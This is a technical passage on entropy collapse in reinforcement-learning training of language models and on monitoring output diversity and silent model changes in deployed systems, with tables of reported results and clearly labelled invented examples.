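High-entropy tokens also matter during sampling. Lowering the temperature only at these tokens reduced accuracy and raising it there improved accuracy, whereas raising it at other tokens could produce nonsense. Troshin and colleagues' sampler improved results by lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens, but only where the model was about to write a number. A less likely number is usually a mistake, while a less likely word such as "however" may start a useful second line of reasoning.

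### Five controllers from 2026

Clip-Higher and a fixed entropy bonus apply the same setting throughout a run. Newer methods measure entropy as training proceeds and adjust the correction.

Petrenko and colleagues propose two, both of which aim for the model's starting entropy. REPO lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones:

new advantage = advantage − β × (ln p + H)

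In the three-option example with β at 0.1, a success with an advantage of 1 counts as 0.96 for the first option and 1.15 for the third. The practical version, REPO-R, makes β proportional to the size of the advantage. The controller doubles the correction after a batch with too little entropy and halves it after one with too much. It can also reverse the correction's sign if entropy stays too high. ADAPO moves DAPO's upper clipping limit between 20% and 32% without changing the advantages.

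Entrocraft, by Li and colleagues, controls entropy by selecting which answers the model trains on. If entropy is below a target range, it discards the answers with positive advantages, so the update only makes failures less likely. If entropy is above the range, it discards the failures instead. The target range can follow a schedule during training.

OPEFO, by Xu and colleagues, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and adds up the two effects. It then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where:

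λ = (total decrease − total increase) / (total decrease + total increase)

If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, λ is 0.5 and both become 1.5. In practice the imbalance was tiny, with an average λ of 0.001. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' mathematical argument that a small change in the weights can turn falling entropy into rising entropy.

The controller STARE switches on when entropy drops below a target. It gives extra weight to the least likely tokens in successful answers, and one version also reduces the weight of the least likely tokens in failed answers.

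| Controller | Signal | What it adjusts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO-R | Entropy compared with its starting value | Each token's advantage | Higher scores than GRPO on mathematics and tool use |
| ADAPO | Entropy compared with its starting value | The upper clipping limit | Higher scores than DAPO on mathematics and tool use |
| Entrocraft | Entropy compared with a scheduled range | Which answers enter the update | Average on three mathematics tests up from 47.2 to about 53 with GRPO, and from 47.4 to 49.8 with GSPO |
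| OPEFO | Balance of predicted increases and decreases | Weight of the two sets of tokens | Average on six mathematics tests up from 50.1 to 52.4, compared with GRPO at one update per batch |
| STARE | Entropy compared with a fixed target | Weight of unlikely tokens | AIME accuracy 4% to 8% above DAPO and other methods |

We can't rank the controllers from these results, because the studies used different models, tests and baselines. The choice of baseline can greatly change the reported gain. OPEFO scored 6.9 points more than ordinary GRPO, but 4.6 of those points came from making a single update per batch, with a learning rate to match. Petrenko and colleagues' best scores on AppWorld, a test of tool use, also came from a method with one update per batch and no entropy controller.

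The paper's strongest evidence for preserving entropy comes from training the same model on a second task. Models trained on mathematics with GRPO then did much worse at learning AppWorld than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R, and the same happened when AppWorld came first and mathematics second. A developer who plans further training therefore has a reason to preserve entropy even if the current scores look good.

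The best entropy target may be one that declines during training. With Entrocraft's target fixed at 0.5 nats, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples, because a model that seldom fails has few failures to learn from. With a target that declined linearly from 0.6–0.7 nats to 0.1–0.2, training stayed stable for 400,000 samples. The most successful schedule therefore gradually reduced the effective number of next tokens from about 1.9 to about 1.2.

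### When more entropy doesn't help

Xu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggests that an entropy bonus is not enough, because low entropy is only part of the problem. The last column shows the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | Entropy during training | Average accuracy, six tests | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Collapses | 45.5 | 59.8 |
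| GRPO, one update per batch | Collapses | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | Grows out of control after about 400 steps | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Clip-Higher | Oscillates | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| OPEFO | Steady | 52.4 | 62.4 |

The model trained with the entropy bonus had higher average accuracy than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, but it solved about three fewer of the 30 problems in 32 attempts, where extra variety should have helped most. Its answers also suddenly grew longer when its entropy rose sharply. The model trained using GRPO with one update per batch had almost no entropy left, but it did better than both the entropy-bonus and Clip-Higher models in both columns. It led the Clip-Higher model by only about one problem in the last column.

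Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test problems themselves. This makes every method look better than it would on new problems and may hide the worst effects of the runaway entropy.

Li and colleagues also found little benefit from an entropy bonus. Adding one to GRPO lowered average accuracy from 47.2% to 47.0% and the share of problems solved in 32 attempts from 74.0% to 71.9%. With GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of tokens, the bonus left average accuracy unchanged and raised the share solved in 32 attempts from 72.0% to 73.8%.

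Lowering entropy can even improve performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which training a model to *minimise* its entropy had this effect, and notes that such findings leave it unclear whether entropy affects performance directly. Petrenko and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A good base model already tends to give correct answers higher probability, so shifting more probability to its likeliest answers makes a single attempt more accurate, even when the reward is random. The drawback appears over many attempts, because the model has lost some of the less likely answers that were also correct.

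A bonus for uncertainty rewards all uncertainty equally. Training can therefore increase the bonus by making the model less certain how a word ends, which adds errors but no new ideas.

### Telling learning from collapse

A model that has learned something should usually become more certain, so a falling entropy curve isn't enough to justify stopping a run. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, built this into a rule for an agent that researches questions over as many as 75 rounds of tool use:

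1. Look for a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau in reward.
2. If both occur, go back to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restoring the state of the optimiser as well as the model.
3. Resume with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.
4. Continue until reward reaches a new plateau.

The second condition keeps the rule from interrupting a run that is still improving. This condition can't distinguish a model that has stopped exploring from one that has reached the limit of its ability, but the result of the restart can. If the new plateau is no higher than the old one, a lack of exploration probably wasn't what held the model back.

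Tai and colleagues went back to step 20 in their main run. They changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so the evidence that entropy made the difference is limited. They also measured the score at step 25 with a budget of 75 tool rounds, and a larger budget could raise the score on its own.

Training reward is a weak guide for this decision. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the two versions of GRPO that collapsed also earned the highest training reward. Scores on problems not used in training, measured with both one attempt and many attempts per problem, are more useful.

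| As entropy falls | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from one attempt and from many both rise | The model is learning | Continue |
| The score from one attempt rises and the score from many falls | The model is concentrating on answers it already preferred | Decide whether users will need several attempts |
| Reward is flat and most groups are entirely correct | The training problems have become too easy | Add harder problems |
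| Reward is flat and many groups are entirely wrong | The model is stuck, or the problems are too hard | Sample the same problems from an earlier checkpoint |

These comparisons are unreliable with too few test questions. Verma writes that version five's slowly falling entropy was helping, citing accuracy gains of 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another between steps 500 and 750. Each set had around 36 questions, so the model answered only about three more questions correctly on the first set and two more on the second. When Verma retested step 750 with 500 questions per set, the scores dropped from 41.7% to 35.0% and from 66.7% to 55.6%.

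Behaviour can give an earlier warning than reward. In some of Verma's later runs, the number of turns the agent took changed about 15 steps before the reward fell. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is also worth tracking. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that calibration was worse when entropy collapse was more severe. It also reports that entropy fell faster on prompts like those in training than on other prompts, so measuring only the training prompts will overstate how much the model's outputs have narrowed on other prompts.

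Numerical precision can also affect entropy, so it makes sense to check it before changing the algorithm. Clipping depends on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which software calculates from their logarithms. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding the logarithms to a common 16-bit format makes the ratio too high on average. The ratio then reaches the upper clipping limit too early and the lower limit too late, which makes it harder for unlikely tokens to gain probability. When they removed this rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose in a DAPO run where it had been collapsing. Some collapses that other researchers have reported may have had the same cause.

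### Rewarding variety directly

All of these controllers act on next-token entropy, which can rise without making the answers differ more in meaning. For a developer who wants that difference, it makes more sense to reward it directly.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) controls concentration through its choice of preference pairs. It samples a pool of answers to each prompt, scores them for quality and measures how unusual each one is within the pool. Each pair then consists of a rare, high-quality answer as the preferred one and a common, low-quality answer as the rejected one. Ordinary preference training pairs the best answer with the worst regardless of rarity, so nothing in it protects an unusual answer that is nearly as good as the best.

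DARLING, also from 2025, applies the idea to RL. It uses a trained classifier to judge which answers in a group mean the same thing, then multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how different it is from the rest. Suppose six of eight equally good stories share one plot and the other two share another. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven stories, and each of the two differs from six, so each story with the rarer plot earns three times the reward before any rescaling. Multiplying has an advantage over adding a bonus, because an answer with a quality score of zero earns nothing however unusual it is. DARLING reports higher quality and more variety in both writing and competition mathematics.

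When a program can check the answers, a developer may not need a measure of meaning. Petrenko and colleagues cite one method that rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts, and another that gives extra reward to correct solutions to which the model assigned low probability. The first method rewards two different approaches more than two copies of one if they succeed on different problems, so it encourages only variety that helps to solve problems.

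Rewarding variety of meaning also has weaknesses. The classifier has to compare 28 pairs in a group of eight answers, and a model may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by changing names and settings that the classifier wrongly treats as a new plot. A group of eight is also too small to show much about rare ideas. Token entropy takes almost no computation to record and doesn't depend on another model's judgement, so it is the better warning signal during a run. As a training objective, variety of meaning is better for open-ended writing, and success over several attempts is better for tasks that have a checker.

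## Monitoring concentration in a deployed system

A developer can track entropy during training, but the operator of a finished product usually has only its outputs. The supplier may replace the model without notice, and a colleague may edit the system prompt or the sampling settings. To find out whether such changes have made the outputs more or less varied, the operator has to measure concentration regularly and compare the results with earlier ones.

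### A monitoring routine

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and divide it by task type, because a fall in spread may be welcome in calculations and a fault in story ideas. Aim for at least 30 prompts per type.
2. Draw about 20 answers to each prompt, using the product's own system prompt and sampling settings.
3. Record a baseline. Keep the raw answers, the settings, the model version and the version of any model that groups answers by meaning.
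4. Repeat the draws every week and after every known change. For each prompt, subtract the baseline value from the new one. Average these differences within each task type and calculate a 95% interval.
5. Raise an alert if the interval excludes zero and the average difference exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance.

Prompts differ greatly, and subtracting prompt by prompt removes most of that variation. The interval should count each prompt as one observation. Forty prompts with 20 draws each give 800 answers, but if the model has become repetitive on one prompt, all 20 answers to that prompt reflect the same change.

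Each comparison should use the original baseline, not the previous week's results. If the effective number of answers fell by 2% a week, each weekly change would be small, but after a year the number would be down by 65%.

Alerts need to cover rises in spread as well as falls. A rise on factual prompts means the answers disagree more often, and a rise on open prompts may mean the text is becoming incoherent. An operator who checks 12 measures every week at the 95% level should expect about 31 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Confirming each alert with fresh draws would reduce that to between one and two.

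*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) recommends running such checks continuously on live traffic. Live outputs show what users receive, but their variety depends on what users ask as well as on the model. A fixed prompt set is better for detecting a change in the system, so it makes sense to use both.

### An invented case

Suppose a company runs a writing assistant and its supplier updates the model. The company has 40 factual prompts and 40 open ones, such as "Suggest a theme for a school play", and draws 20 answers to each. For every open prompt, it calculates the share of the 190 pairs of answers in which both express the same idea. The figures below are invented.

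| Measure | Before | After | Average paired difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, factual prompts | 87.0% | 87.1% | +0.1 points (−1.5 to +1.7) |
| Judge's score per answer, open prompts | 4.3 of 5 | 4.3 of 5 | 0.0 (−0.1 to +0.1) |
| Branching factor (BF), open prompts | 1.31 | 1.30 | −0.01 (−0.03 to +0.01) |
| Matching pairs, open prompts | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 (+0.06 to +0.14) |
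| Effective answers, open prompts | 10 | 5 | |

Two schools that ask for a theme now get the same one a fifth of the time instead of a tenth, so the effective number of answers, calculated from the matching pairs, has halved. BF hardly moved because the new model varies its wording as much as the old one did. If the company had compared the two averages without pairing the prompts, the interval for the increase in the share of matching pairs might have been twice as wide, from 0.02 to 0.18.

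The company should next read the answers to the prompts whose results changed most, to check whether the grouping model made mistakes. If the loss is real, it can ask for several themes per call or go back to the old model while the supplier still offers it.

### Why quality scores miss the loss

The judge in this case scored each answer separately, so 20 copies of a good answer would get 20 good scores. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if its values look the same as they would in a healthy system and no other signal in use reveals the problem. The blindness is "incidental" if the available data could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right measurement, and "structural" if no measurement of those data could reveal it.

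The company could have found the writing assistant's problem by comparing answers it already had. Bajaj describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where reward rises and individual outputs score well while the model loses diversity. A language-model judge can detect some of this loss if it is told to assess diversity and given several answers to read together.

It is unclear how often this happens in deployed systems. Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. But the collection includes failures unrelated to language models, such as those of the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, and it can't include undiscovered failures.

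Pandey describes a recommendation system that began showing repetitive content while its accuracy measures stayed good. The team confirmed the problem one to two weeks later by calculating the entropy of the outputs and counting the distinct creators in each session. The account includes no diversity figures, so Pandey simulated a similar collapse with 100 outputs a week. The last column below converts the published entropies to effective numbers.

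| Week | Categories in use | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 2.6 |

Bajaj cites these results as empirical data, but Pandey deliberately held accuracy steady. The results illustrate what a collapse could look like, but they do not show that accuracy usually stays flat during one. They also cannot support Pandey's claim that entropy falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does, because accuracy never falls in them.

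The table is more useful as another example of normalised entropy reversing a ranking. The published entropies appear to be divided by the logarithm of the number of categories in use that week. By that measure, week 4 looks slightly healthier than week 1, although the system has lost more than half its categories by then. Dividing by the logarithm of 20 every week or reporting the effective number of categories would avoid the problem.

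### Detecting changes that nobody announced

The routine in the invented case takes 1,600 calls, which is too many to repeat every hour. On services that return log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect that something has changed:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this to build up an earlier batch of responses and a later one.
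3. Average each token's log-probability within each batch, and take the mean absolute difference between the batches.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two batches many times and recalculate the difference. Flag a change if the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to their weights, or deleting some weights. The table compares it with two methods that need only text. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher value to a pair of different models than to two batches from the same model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

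| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of texts sampled from 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two scores overlap, so the difference in cost is the clearer result. For some changes, the new method was also far more sensitive. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was deleted, and the text comparison only when half were.

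Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They set a strict threshold, but no provider confirmed a change, so nobody knows how many were false alarms. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

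The method detects any systematic change, including new hardware that users would never notice, but it doesn't show whether the outputs became more or less varied. It may also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a preference for shorter answers. It therefore works best as a trigger for the full routine. Without a check like this, an operator may have to rely on informal reports. Bajaj notes that in March 2023, GPT-4's behaviour had been different for about a week before reports on developer forums brought the change to light.

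### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs

Sending the same prompt at temperature 0 and comparing the answers is a simpler way to check for changes, but the answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a machine rounded every step to a whole number, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explains that the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the calculations, so the log-probabilities can show the small fluctuations mentioned earlier depending on how busy the server is.

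At temperature 0, these differences matter only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. If the two tokens swap places, the model continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change too. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a swap at each token, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one swap.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the fluctuations in four models on chips from Nvidia and Huawei. The fluctuations were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for those close to 0 or 1. Their size was similar in all four models. Models that are more concentrated or write shorter answers should therefore be more repeatable at temperature 0.

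Fu and colleagues expect these fluctuations to affect text at higher temperatures as well. Chauvin and colleagues consider them far smaller than the ordinary randomness of sampling. The second view is probably the better guide for monitoring, because if a token's probability fluctuates around a steady average, its frequency over many draws will stay close to that average.

Like batching, caching can make a model answer the same request differently. Servers often store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text comes up again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies this effect, with every request sent alone to rule out batching. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. An operator who switches hosts should therefore record a new baseline, even if the model has the same name.

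A quick test can miss the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) looked for numerical differences in a small Qwen model at several batch sizes. It found none with 512-token sequences, but with 384-token sequences more than half of the steps differed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, and none did at 32.

Operators who run their own servers can get identical outputs, but this lowers throughput. One way is to use calculations that don't depend on the batch. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second, but when one of the requests required identical outputs, the whole batch slowed to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of each calculation fixed, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-independent approach.

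### Confident predictions that are easy to overturn

Even on a perfectly repeatable server, a concentrated prediction may not survive a small change to the model's internal state or to the prompt. Earlier, the margin that Liu and colleagues calculated for internal changes was almost unrelated to concentration among high-confidence predictions. They define it as:

margin = ε / √(Σ pᵢ² × ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

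Here ε is the largest acceptable change in the next-token distribution, wᵢ is the list of numbers the model uses to score token i, and μ is the average of those lists, weighted by each token's probability. A prediction has a small margin if its likely tokens have very different lists. A concentrated prediction can still have a small margin, and Liu and colleagues call such a prediction "confident but unstable".

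Across 309 more varied prompts, the margin was larger when the prediction was more spread out (correlation 0.95), because the margin describes change in the whole distribution. If thousands of tokens share the probability, a small internal shift barely alters the overall distribution, but it could easily swap the top two tokens. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the top token will stay the same.

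Rewording a prompt can be a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a school math problem that it answered correctly. When they added the clarification "7 days" to the question, the model answered incorrectly, yet the effective number of next tokens fell from 1.54 to 1.04. The margin rose from 8 to 47, so the wrong answer was also harder to change by altering the model's internal state. This was only one math problem, but they also cite studies in which formatting changed accuracy by up to 76% and the order of the examples moved it between 54% and 93%.

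To check for this, an operator can add several wordings of each prompt to the fixed set and compare the output distributions as well as their entropies. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 under one wording and 0.03 under another, with "no" taking the rest, both distributions have an entropy of 0.13 nats. But their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.56 nats, on a scale from zero for identical distributions to a maximum of 0.69. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) builds a robustness metric from this kind of divergence at each step of the output, mainly to study deliberate attacks.

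### Using low confidence as a trigger

Concentration can also guide decisions while the system is running. When confidence is low, the operator can have a person review the answer, draw more answers and take a vote, or stop an attempt early.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) applies early stopping to reasoning problems. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the method tracks confidence over a moving stretch of tokens. It stops an attempt if confidence drops below a threshold, which it sets from a first batch of complete attempts at the same problem. It then chooses an answer by a vote among the attempts that weren't stopped. On AIME 2025, the paper reports accuracy of up to 99.9% and a reduction of up to 84.7% in the number of tokens generated. These are the best results from several models and settings, on only 30 problems. Because the threshold is relative to other attempts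 at the same problem, the method can identify the least confident attempts but can't detect when every attempt is wrong.

Human review has a similar weakness if it covers only the least confident answers, because it misses confident mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the 150 least confident answers include 60 of the wrong ones. If a reviewer corrects those 60, the error rate falls from 10% to 4%. The other 40 mistakes reach users with high confidence, like the wrong answer to the "7 days" problem. Reviewing a random 200 of the confident answers as well would find about nine of these mistakes, enough to estimate how many the trigger misses.

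In a system with several steps, the average confidence can be high even when confidence in one step is low. Pandey describes a pipeline that selected the wrong client from two near-duplicate records. Every later step was consistent with that choice, and the team took several days to notice the error. In a constructed five-step version, the first step has a confidence of 0.31 and the other four average 0.875, so the average across all five is 0.76. A threshold of 0.7 would catch the error only if the operator applied it to each step separately.

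### Repetition that no single user sees

Someone who asks for one fictional biography can't tell that the same name has been given to many other people. When Reif and colleagues sampled short biographies of a made-up historical figure, most of the characters were called Elara. One researcher they interviewed wanted to see such patterns before the model was available through an API, so she recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts by hand hundreds of times.

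An operator already has the outputs and can count how often different users receive the same name, plot or recommendation. Even a modest rate can matter within a group. If 30 students in a class each asked for a character name, and the names matched at the 7.3% rate from the earlier study of fiction, about 32 of the 435 pairs of students would get the same name. The teacher would probably notice the repetition, even though each name would look ordinary on its own.

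That study achieved a 0.4% rate with a running tally of used names. At that rate, only about two pairs in the class would match. An operator could keep one tally for all users, which requires storing only the names, not the users' texts. The study applied the tally to generated stories, so an operator would still need to check that it works as well on live requests with different wordings.

### Rare outputs

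The people Reif and colleagues interviewed considered outliers disproportionately important for reliability and safety, but concentration measures are particularly poor at revealing them. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes only about 0.0009 nats to the entropy, far less than the week-to-week noise in any monitoring routine. Yet it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 calls, and a service with a million calls a day would produce it about 100 times daily. So low entropy is not evidence that a model never produces harmful outputs.

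Sampling helps only if the sample is very large. The 1,600 weekly draws in the invented case would have a 15% chance of including such an output. If they contained no harmful outputs, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate on those prompts was below about 1 in 530. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 draws with no harmful outputs.

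Truncation offers limited protection, because a rare output need not contain a rare token. Four tokens that each have a probability of 0.1 produce an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 could keep all four. A more direct safeguard is to check every live output for harmful content. In the service with a million calls a day, a filter that caught 90% of the harmful outputs would reduce the number reaching users from about 100 a day to about 10.
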